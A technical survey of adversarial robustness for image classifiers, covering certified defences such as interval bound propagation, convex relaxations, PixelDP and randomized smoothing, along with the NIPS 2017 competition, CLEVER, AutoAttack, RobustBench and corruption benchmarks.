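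The search makes this classifier impractical for deep networks, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argued, partly from Schmidt and colleagues' results, that a lack of data limits robust classification more than a lack of computation does. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% without detection at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data scored about 79% at 4/255.

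Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. LID's reported results on MNIST implied at least 99% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.1, where the best classifier reached 72%. Many of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case, which Ma and colleagues, at least, had not claimed. Weak attacks are much more likely to explain the results than a real benefit from extra computation at test time, but the comparison does not rule out that benefit, so it does not prove that any detector fails. Other researchers had already broken several of the 12.

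Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. Allowing a defence to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the perturbation size it can withstand, if one ignores the computation needed for the search. Results for provably robust defences fit this well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and one detector had 37% at 8/255.

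Designers of newer detectors attack them directly. *USAD* (2026) uses a PGD attack that both raises the classifier's loss and lowers the detection score. Tramèr's test is a quick way to check whether such an attack was strong enough. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier reached 72% at a budget of 8 levels in 2026, so a detector that scores much higher than that at 16 levels probably needs to be tested with a stronger attack.

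## Defences with a proof

The only evidence for each defence so far is that certain attacks failed against it, and a stronger attack might still succeed. In 2017 and 2018, several groups tried to prove that no attack could succeed if it changed the image by no more than a stated amount. They did so for small changes, though usually with some loss of accuracy on clean images.

### What a certificate covers

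A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular image, within a given norm and budget, alters a particular classifier's answer. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. Certified error is the remainder.

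Accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out. If 60% of images are classified correctly under PGD and 45% have a certificate, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the two. Some of the other 15% may have adversarial examples that PGD missed, and the proof method may be too weak to certify the rest. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an adversarial example that PGD missed. With 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, PGD found no change of up to 0.1 that stopped a small network from reading a digit as an eight, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network read it as a two.

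A certified prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified on every image, so certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. A certificate also does not cover larger changes, or changes that fit the budget only in another norm.

The defender has to run the certification check again for each new image. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, suggest using the check as a detector that flags any image it cannot certify. It catches every attack within the allowed perturbation size that turns a correct answer into a wrong one, but it also flags some clean images.

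### Interval bounds by hand

An exact solver can determine whether an adversarial example exists, but in the worst case it has to try every on/off combination of the ReLU units. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that this could take hours for a single image, even on a network with a few hundred hidden units. Most certified defences therefore compute a quick bound that may understate the network's robustness but never overstates it.

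Interval arithmetic gives the simplest bound. Suppose a network takes two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, computes z = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), and classifies the image as "cat" if the score 1.5z − 0.5 is positive. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, so x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.4].

1. The value of 2x₁ − x₂ is lowest at 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and highest at 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0.
2. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so z lies in [0.4, 1.0].
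3. The score lies between 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1 and 1.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.0.

The score is positive throughout, so no allowed change can alter the answer "cat". For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, the same calculation takes the midpoints m and half-widths r of the incoming intervals and returns

m′ = Wm + b, r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The bounds for a full network cost about as much as two ordinary forward passes.

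The bounds from interval arithmetic can be very loose, because it ignores how values depend on each other. If x lies in [0.4, 0.6], then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as independent and returns [0.4 − 0.6, 0.6 − 0.4] = [−0.2, 0.2]. All the units in a layer depend on the same pixels, so this error recurs at every layer, and for an ordinary deep network the final intervals are often too wide to prove anything.

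### Convex relaxations

Wong and Kolter kept more of these connections. The set of final-layer outputs that an attacker can reach has a complicated shape, so they enclosed it in a larger convex set, one without dents or holes. If every point in the larger set gives the correct label, so does every point the attacker can reach.

ReLU is the only part of the network that is not linear. When a unit's input v may be anywhere between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, they replace z = max(0, v) with three linear conditions:

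z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u(v − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 3, an input of 0 may now produce any output from 0 to 0.75, although the real unit returns 0. This slack makes the bound pessimistic, but it lets a linear program find the correct class's smallest lead over a rival, and any local minimum of a linear program is also its global minimum.

Solving such a program for every image and every rival class would still take too long. Each linear program has a dual, a second problem, and any valid solution to the dual gives a bound on the first. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces a valid dual solution. The resulting bound is differentiable, so they could train a network to improve it.

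On MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.1, the convolutional network with certified training had an error rate of 1.80% on clean digits and 4.11% under PGD, with a certified upper bound of 5.82%. Its true worst-case error is therefore between 4.11% and 5.82%. The same network with ordinary training had an error rate of 1.07% on clean digits and 81.68% under PGD. Certified training took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

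Raghunathan and colleagues started from the gradient. Let f(x) be the wrong class's lead over the correct one, so that an attack succeeds if it makes f positive. Where FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, they used the steepest gradient anywhere in the budget:

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ε · the maximum over allowed x′ of ‖∇f(x′)‖₁

For a network with one hidden layer, they bounded this maximum with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix. The program depends only on the weights, so it is solved once for each pair of classes and the result applies to every image. On MNIST at 0.1, the certified error was 35%. The network's error was 4.2% on clean digits and about 15% under PGD.

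Much of the gap between 35% and 5.82% comes from the network design. When Wong and Kolter trained the same two-layer design with their own method, its certified error was 26%, and its clean error was higher than in Raghunathan and colleagues' version. Each group's bound was nearly useless on the other group's network. The semidefinite bound gave a certified error of 93% on Wong and Kolter's network, and the linear bound gave 99% on Raghunathan and colleagues', although PGD fooled these networks on only 22% and 15% of images, respectively. A poor certificate is thus weak evidence that a network is easy to attack. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later extended the semidefinite method to ReLU networks of any depth and obtained useful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained with it.

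### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues showed that the crude interval bound can beat both relaxations if the network trains on it. For each image, they took the lowest logit the bound allows for the correct class and the highest it allows for every other class. They computed the usual loss on these worst-case logits and combined it with the loss on the clean image. Training with the full ε from the start was unstable, so they gradually raised ε from 0 and gave the worst-case loss more weight.

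The network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. On CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, interval arithmetic alone gave a certified error of 68.44%, and an exact solver given up to 10 minutes per image lowered this only to 67.96%. At 2 levels, the solver made a larger difference, lowering the certified error from 55.88% to 49.98%.

The table compares certified errors under L∞ budgets. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses random projections to speed up Wong and Kolter's method. It also combines several networks in a cascade, which lowers certified error but raises clean error.

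| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35% | – | – |
| Wong and Kolter | 5.82% | – | – |
| *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, one network | 3.7% | 46.1% | 78.2% |
| *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, cascade | 3.1% | 36.4% | 71% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2.23% | 49.98% | 67.96% |

The paper on scaling reports 71% at a budget of 8 levels. Gowal and colleagues, who left cascades out of their comparison, cite 78.22%, so the lower figure almost certainly comes from a cascade. Interval training certifies 32% of images at the same budget. Mądry and colleagues' wide network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, but without a proof.

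Interval training is also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, 8.5 seconds with PGD and two minutes with the scaled-up version of Wong and Kolter's method. This speed let Gowal and colleagues try ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with a budget of one level. Their network had 84.04% clean error and 93.87% certified error. The certified error is lower than the 99.9% error from always giving the same answer, but still too high to be of much practical use. A PGD-trained network of the same design had 51.52% clean error and 70.03% error under attack.

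### A guarantee for the average loss

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limited the attacker's average change over the dataset instead of the change to each image. If the squared L2 change may average 1 over 100 images, an attacker can move 25 images by a distance of 2 each and leave the rest unchanged.

They replace the hard limit with a penalty. For each image, the attack looks for

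φ(x) = the maximum over x′ of [ J(x′, y) − γ · ‖x′ − x‖₂² ]

When γ is large and the loss is smooth, the penalty outweighs any upward curve in the loss. The expression in brackets then has a single peak, so gradient ascent finds the true worst case, which PGD cannot promise. For an average budget ρ, the worst-case average loss is at most

γρ + the average of φ(x) + a term for sampling error

A large γ means a small budget. ReLU units are not smooth, so Sinha and colleagues used ELU, a smooth alternative. On MNIST, their chosen γ gave a single peak for 98% of the training images. The network still had at least 99% accuracy on clean images, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual.

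The guarantee bounds an average loss, so it does not guarantee robustness for any particular image. It also gives no certified error at a fixed ε that could be compared with those in the table. Sinha and colleagues plotted the guarantee without its sampling term, which they concede may be too large for practical use in security-critical settings.

### PixelDP

None of these methods gave a useful guarantee for full-size ImageNet photographs. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) provided one using random noise in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a standard for protecting personal data that requires the output of a randomised computation to depend only slightly on any one record in a database. Their defence, PixelDP, treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

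The defence adds noise to the image or an early layer, and averages the network's class scores over many draws. Let Sₖ(x) be the average score for class k. If the noise is strong enough for attacks of size L, then for every change δ up to that size

Sₖ(x) ≤ eᵃ · Sₖ(x + δ) + b

where a and b depend on the amount of noise. An attack can therefore lower the top score and raise its rivals only so far. The label k has a certificate if

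Sₖ(x) > e²ᵃ · (the highest other score) + (1 + eᵃ) · b

Lecuyer and colleagues trained with a = 1 and b = 0.05. If the top score is 0.85 and the next is 0.05, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.56, which is below the top score, so the label is certified. If the scores are 0.80 and 0.10, the right-hand side is 0.92, which is above the top score, so there is no certificate.

Computation after the noise is added cannot weaken the guarantee, so Lecuyer and colleagues could put a small noisy autoencoder in front of an existing Inception v3. On ImageNet, the combination had a certified error of 41% for L2 changes below 0.09, and its clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. A noisier version had a certified error of 60% for changes up to 0.2. These limits are tiny. A change of 0.09 spread evenly over the 268,203 input values moves each by less than a twentieth of a brightness level.

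The defence estimates the average scores from samples, so its certificate holds only with high probability. A typical certificate required 300 samples and took 42 times as long as a single prediction.

### Randomised smoothing

The random defences of the same period, such as resizing and pruning, came with no proof. PixelDP had one, but its bound wasted much of the protection that the noise provided. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen and colleagues, replaced it with a much larger radius. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often. If that label has probability p, above one half, no L2 change smaller than

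R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the point below which 90% of a standard normal variable's values fall. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. By PixelDP's condition, the same noise and the same votes would certify only about 0.2.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of labels for a given p, the probability that a noisy copy of the image gets the correct label. In this arrangement, a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack separates the correct label from the others. Moving the image a distance R towards the boundary lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ). The label loses its majority when this reaches one half, at R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

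Certifying a large radius takes many samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius grows only to 1.91. Raising σ also extends the radius, but the network then has to recognise noisier images.

Ordinary classifiers are bad at classifying noisy images. Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, passes the noisy image through a denoiser before giving it to an existing classifier. The proof makes no assumption about the underlying network, so it also applies to the denoiser and classifier combined. Later versions use a diffusion model as the denoiser. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes this procedure, which is nearly the same as DiffPure's, except that smoothing counts the classifier's votes over many noisy copies of the image to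 obtain a certificate.

According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), diffusion denoisers have produced the strongest L2 certificates so far. But they misestimate the noise, which changes the images that reach the classifier. The paper trains the classifier to be robust to these changes and reports higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

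### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing now competes with networks designed to have limited sensitivity to input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains how to compute a certificate from this constant and the top class's lead over the runner-up. In L2, the lead can shrink by at most √2 · K times the size of the input change, so a lead of 1.0 with K = 1 certifies a radius of 0.71. The certificate requires a single forward pass (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026) and no sampling.

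*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz methods the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8 levels. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled a Lipschitz network to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy up to 8 points higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at a budget of 1.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports some of the highest recent figures for L2 certificates. Its defence, HyCAS, has a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. The strongest rivals in the same comparison reached about 39% and 31%. HyCAS's best clean accuracies are 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet.

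The HyCAS figures need an independent check. The paper also reports 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. Under the smoothing formula, this would require p to be within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, which no practical number of samples could establish. The result must therefore depend on some further argument, and the figures for competing methods are a safer guide to what certified defences can do.

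### Small budgets, one norm and high cost

These radii are still small for large images. An L2 change of 0.75 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by about 3.5 levels, and a change of 1.5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph shifts each value by about one level. An L2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on the photograph to cover every L∞ change of 8 levels.

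A defence built for one norm may also work poorly against attacks in another. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP was about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network to moderate L2 attacks. Under an L∞ attack of size 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy was 0%, compared with 22% for their network.

Certified defences also require a lot of computation or reduce accuracy on clean images. Smoothing with a diffusion model requires denoising every noisy copy of every image, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested only 250 ImageNet images, so accuracies near 50% have a margin of error of about ±6 points. Lipschitz networks avoid the repeated runs, but in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), tuning one for certified accuracy reduced its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.5% to 74%. The same paper argues that robust training needs larger networks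 and about ten times more data than researchers now use.

Wong and Kolter raised a more basic objection to their own method, that real attackers need not keep their changes within a bound on any norm. They cited specially made glasses that fooled face recognition and simple rotations that fooled image classifiers. An L2 radius of 1.5 allows a full-range change to only two of a photograph's 150,528 values, so printed glasses are far outside what the certificate covers.

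## Competitions and scores for adversarial robustness

Proofs of robustness cover only small changes to an image, so researchers judge most defences by how well they withstand attacks. In 2017 and 2018 the designers of a defence usually chose those attacks, and the choice varied between teams. In competitions, rival teams chose the attacks instead. From 2019 researchers began to agree on rules, a standard set of attacks and a public ranking.

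### The 2017 competition

Google Brain ran a three-track competition at NIPS 2017, a large machine learning conference. Entrants in the non-targeted and targeted attack tracks submitted programs that altered images to fool an unknown classifier, and entrants in the defence track submitted a classifier. The organisers ran every attack against every defence. Attack programs could not test images on the defences, so they had to rely on transfer from other classifiers.

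According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers wanted photographs that no entrant had seen. They collected 1,000 for development and 5,000 for the final round, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This method probably favoured images that were easy to classify. Tramèr and colleagues report that their ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, which served as a baseline defence, classified 97.9% of the clean images correctly, compared with 79.8% in their own ImageNet tests.

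Programs received images in batches of 100 and had 500 seconds for each batch. The organisers drew a random L∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels for every batch, told the attack programs what it was, and clipped any change that exceeded it. The score of a defence d was

the average over attacks a and images x of [ 1 if d(a(x)) = y, otherwise 0 ]

where a(x) is the altered image and y the correct label. An attack's score was its success rate over all images and defences. The final round had 107 defences, 91 non-targeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. Attacks that crashed or ran out of time did not count towards the defences' scores, and the published totals imply that 145 attacks did count.

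TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its defence was a version of the guided denoiser by Liao and colleagues, who trained one denoiser for each of four networks, two of them ensemble-trained, and averaged the networks' logits. The training images came from 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterative attacks on several networks at once.

For the attack tracks, the team added momentum to iterative FGSM:

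g ← μ · g + ∇J(x′, y) / ‖∇J(x′, y)‖₁

x′ ← Clip( x′ + α · sign(g) )

The running total g includes earlier gradients. If μ = 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel are +3, +2 and −1, g takes the values 3, 5 and 4, so the third step still raises the pixel, whereas ordinary iterative FGSM would lower it. The team argued that ordinary iterative attacks get stuck in poor local maxima specific to the network they were computed on, and that momentum moves the search past them. The non-targeted version fooled the defences 78.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the FGSM baseline.

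### Average and worst-case scores

After the competition, the organisers also computed each defence's accuracy under the single attack that harmed it most.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TsAIL (guided denoisers) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim (random resizing and padding) | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
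| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Baseline (ensemble-trained network) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The average covers 145 attacks, so each one determines only 0.7% of it. The winner's worst attack fooled it on 88% of images but lowered its average by just 0.6 points. A real attacker would use that attack every time. The entry that did best against its worst attack came 24th. The baseline's 1.9% is harder to interpret because the organisers had given the baselines to all the entrants, so some teams probably computed their perturbations directly on that network.

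Averaging makes more sense for ranking attacks, because an attacker who cannot find out which defence is in use wants a method that usually works. But the winning non-targeted attack succeeded on only 13.6% of images against its most resistant defence. The runner-up had almost the same average but succeeded on at least 34.1% of images against every defence. Every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence.

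Accuracy under the worst single attack can still overstate a defence's robustness, because different attacks may fool it on different images. Suppose a defence classifies ten clean images correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B on images 4 to 7. Its accuracy is 60% under each attack, so its average and worst scores are both 60%. An attacker who can choose either attack for each image fools it on images 1 to 7, which reduces its accuracy to 30%. Moraes's 53.6% is therefore only an upper limit on his entry's accuracy against an attacker free to choose among the submitted attacks for each image. Later evaluations often count an image as correct only if the defence classifies it correctly under every attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, requires the network to classify the clean version and all four attacked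 versions correctly.

### Fixed networks and attackers who can ask questions

Mądry and colleagues set up public challenges on MNIST and CIFAR-10, publishing a trained network for each dataset and inviting anyone to attack it within the perturbation budget used in training. Because the network stays the same, each stronger attack lowers the known upper limit on its robust accuracy. The challenges test each network thoroughly but do not compare defences.

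The organisers of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge wanted attacks tailored to each defence. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues argued that the generic perturbations of 2017 were much easier to withstand than an attack made for a specific model (*Adversarial Vision Challenge*, 2018). Attack programs could send each model up to 1,000 versions of an image and receive the label it returned, but not its probabilities or gradients. Models had to return the same answer for the same image every time, which ruled out fresh randomness at test time. The competition used Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes.

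Models competed on how large a change the attacks needed, with no fixed budget. The score of a model m was

the median over images x of [ the minimum over the top five attacks a of ‖a(x, m) − x‖₂ ]

The minimum applies to each image separately, so this score follows the per-image rule. The median is the size of change at which half of the images have been misclassified, so it can rank models differently from accuracy at a fixed budget. Suppose the smallest successful changes for five images are 0.1, 0.1, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on one model, and 0.8 for every image on another. The first model has the better median, 1.0 against 0.8, but at a budget of 0.5 it classifies only 60% of the images correctly, while the second classifies 100% correctly.

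A limit of 1,000 queries is also low for images with 12,288 values. An attacker with more time might find much smaller changes, so the scores measure robustness only to this restricted attacker.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES and reports that the method won the defence track. Attacks on it needed a mean L2 change 11.41% larger than attacks on the runner-up, although the official score was meant to be a median. *Guessing Smart* (2018), whose attack came second in the targeted track, says that more than 60 teams took part and that most of the winning models used variations of ensemble adversarial training. Denoisers were absent, although one had won the year before. Attackers could now query the whole defence, which may have removed much of the denoiser's advantage.

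### Estimating robustness without an attack

A score that does not depend on any attack would avoid the problem of weak ones. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, which estimates how large a change any attack would need. Let gⱼ(x) be the predicted class's lead over class j, and Lⱼ the largest gradient length of gⱼ anywhere near the image. No L2 change smaller than

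the minimum over j of gⱼ(x) / Lⱼ

can alter the label, provided it stays within the region where Lⱼ applies. If the lead is 3.0 and the gradient is never longer than 6, an attacker has to move the image by at least 0.5.

Lⱼ is hard to find because checking every point is impossible. CLEVER samples 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, computes the gradient at each point and records the length of the longest gradient in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, to these lengths and uses the fitted limit as Lⱼ.

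For random target labels, the average CLEVER score on a 50-layer ResNet was 0.299, and the average change found by the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.647. On Inception v3, the figures were 0.466 and 0.595. A CLEVER score should never exceed the size of a successful attack, but on Inception v3 it did for 23% of the images. Weng and colleagues wrote that the excess was fairly small.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how CLEVER's robustness estimate can be far too high. If a staircase function in front of an undefended network rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels, the predictions hardly change, but the gradient is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER then gives the network the same score as a constant function, which is the highest its search region allows.

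A staircase function is outside CLEVER's stated scope because its jumps are infinitely steep, so Lⱼ has no finite value. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, narrow enough for random sampling to miss. He also pointed out that computers round every number, so real programs never quite meet the requirement that Lⱼ be finite, and CLEVER gives no warning when rounding has hidden the gradient. He stressed that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one.

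To address gradient masking, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) combined the CLEVER score with BPDA, which ignores a non-differentiable input transformation when computing the gradient. This handles transformations that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already allowed for that remedy, and his objection still applies to masking that nobody has noticed.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks

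In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su and colleagues applied several measures to the same 18 undefended networks and 1,000 images. The measures included attack success rates, the size of successful changes to the images, CLEVER scores and transfer of attacks between all 306 ordered pairs of networks.

Success rates were sometimes a misleading measure of robustness. The Carlini-Wagner attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50, a small network, when it had to make the target label's logit exceed every other by at least 40. But the network was one of the most vulnerable when measured by how much an image had to change to fool it. Its logits covered a smaller range, so a margin of 40 was harder to reach.

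Su and colleagues fitted their curve relating accuracy and robustness to only six of the 18 networks, those with the best combinations of the two. AlexNet, with 56.9% accuracy, was the most robust of the 18. MobileNet-0.50 had a similar accuracy, 59.1%, but was among the least robust, so low accuracy alone does not make a network robust. The fitted values also depend on the attacker's goal. At 70% accuracy, the L∞ change is about 0.027 for a random target label and 0.033 for the least likely one.

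How well adversarial perturbations transferred to other networks depended on the network used to compute them. Perturbations computed on the two VGG networks, which have an older and simpler design, fooled all the others unusually often, while those from most other networks worked mainly within the same family. A black-box test can therefore look easy or hard depending on which network its designer uses to compute the perturbations.

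### Why published figures could not be compared

Most defence papers did not share even a dataset and a set of attacks. These four results all describe accuracy under attack:

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Attack | What the attacker knows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD training | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps, any wrong label | Everything | 45.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, feature denoising | ImageNet | L∞, 16/255 | PGD, 2,000 steps, random target | Everything | 42.6% |
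| Guo and colleagues, total variation | ImageNet | L2, about 6% of image length | Carlini-Wagner | The network, but not the transformation | 48.4% |
| Liao and colleagues, logit-loss denoiser | ImageNet | L∞, 16/255 | FGSM and 4-step attack | Neither the denoiser nor the network | 72.2% |

Athalye and Carlini reduced the defence with the highest figure to 0% using a quarter of that budget. The middle two figures differ by under six points, but Guo and colleagues' defence also fell to 0% once the attacker knew about the transformation. Even the first two are hard to compare. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and the second budget is twice as large, which makes defence harder, but a random target makes the attack harder.

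### Common rules

In February 2019, Carlini and researchers from several of the groups covered in this report published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which they planned to keep revising. The paper first requires a defence to state a threat model precise enough that an experiment could disprove its claim of robustness. An attack paper must then stay within the same limits. If a defence claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an L∞ attack may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

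The guidelines also allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out from the classifier's answers. Fresh random numbers qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. Testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence is only a minimum. The guidelines note that Carlini and Wagner regret not having made this clear when they used such an attacker in their study of detectors.

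Worst-case testing can be useful even where no attacker exists, because a deliberate search is much more likely than random trials to find a rare failure. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

### AutoAttack

Even with good guidelines, each team still had to tune its own attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that papers that tried to follow the guidelines could still evaluate their defences badly. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that users would not have to choose any settings.

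Two of its four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. It halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped improving at the current step size.

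The first version maximises cross-entropy. The second uses a loss that large logits cannot disable. Its basic form is

DLR = −( Z_y − the maximum over i ≠ y of Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 5 for "truck", the loss for a cat is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the predictions and this loss unchanged. The probability of "cat", however, goes from 0.88 to a number that the computer rounds to exactly 1, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as it did with defensive distillation. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant and tries nine wrong labels in turn.

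The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, sends the classifier up to 5,000 altered images and doesn't use gradients, so it can expose some defences that only mask their gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Changing the loss lowered measured accuracy more than changing the step size. Over 43 networks, average accuracy under the best fixed-step version of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the DLR loss. Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size, lowered it to 48.53% with the DLR loss. Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers it was more than 10% lower.

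They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, since a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence.

### RobustBench and current scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, fixes the dataset, norm and perturbation budget for each of its lists and tests networks with AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard reports each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest known accuracy under any attack, so a stronger attack can correct an inflated result. RobustBench also records clean accuracy and whether the network was trained on extra data.

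*VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list (L∞ budget 8/255) and 30 from its ImageNet list (L∞ budget 4/255). All the networks date from 2024 or earlier. By 2024, a CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues was listed on RobustBench with an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71%, and the ImageNet list included a score of over 59%. Huang and colleagues' best networks from 2026 scored lower at the same budgets, with 72.03% on CIFAR-10 and about 56% on ImageNet.

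Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network from 2017 had 45.8% accuracy under their own 20-step PGD attack. AutoAttack usually gives lower accuracies than PGD, so robust accuracy has probably improved by somewhat more than 28 points since then.

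## Benchmarks of blur, noise and weather

RobustBench ranks classifiers by how well they withstand adversarial attacks. Most cameras face no attacker, but they go out of focus and have to work in poor light and bad weather. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, argued that classifiers in practice are much more likely to encounter problems like these than adversarial examples.

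### Early tests of image quality

Dodge and Karam tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, applying one distortion at a time and increasing its strength in steps. The networks were VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and a version of AlexNet, a 2012 network that later papers often use as a baseline.

| Distortion | Range tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation 1 to 9 pixels | Large, even for moderate blur |
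| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 10 to 100 levels | Large; average accuracy below 20% at 90 |
| Lower contrast | Blended with more and more plain grey | Fairly small |
| JPEG compression | Quality 20 down to 2, out of 100 | Small until quality fell below 10 |
| JPEG2000 compression | Signal-to-noise ratio 40 down to 20 | Small until the ratio fell below 30 |

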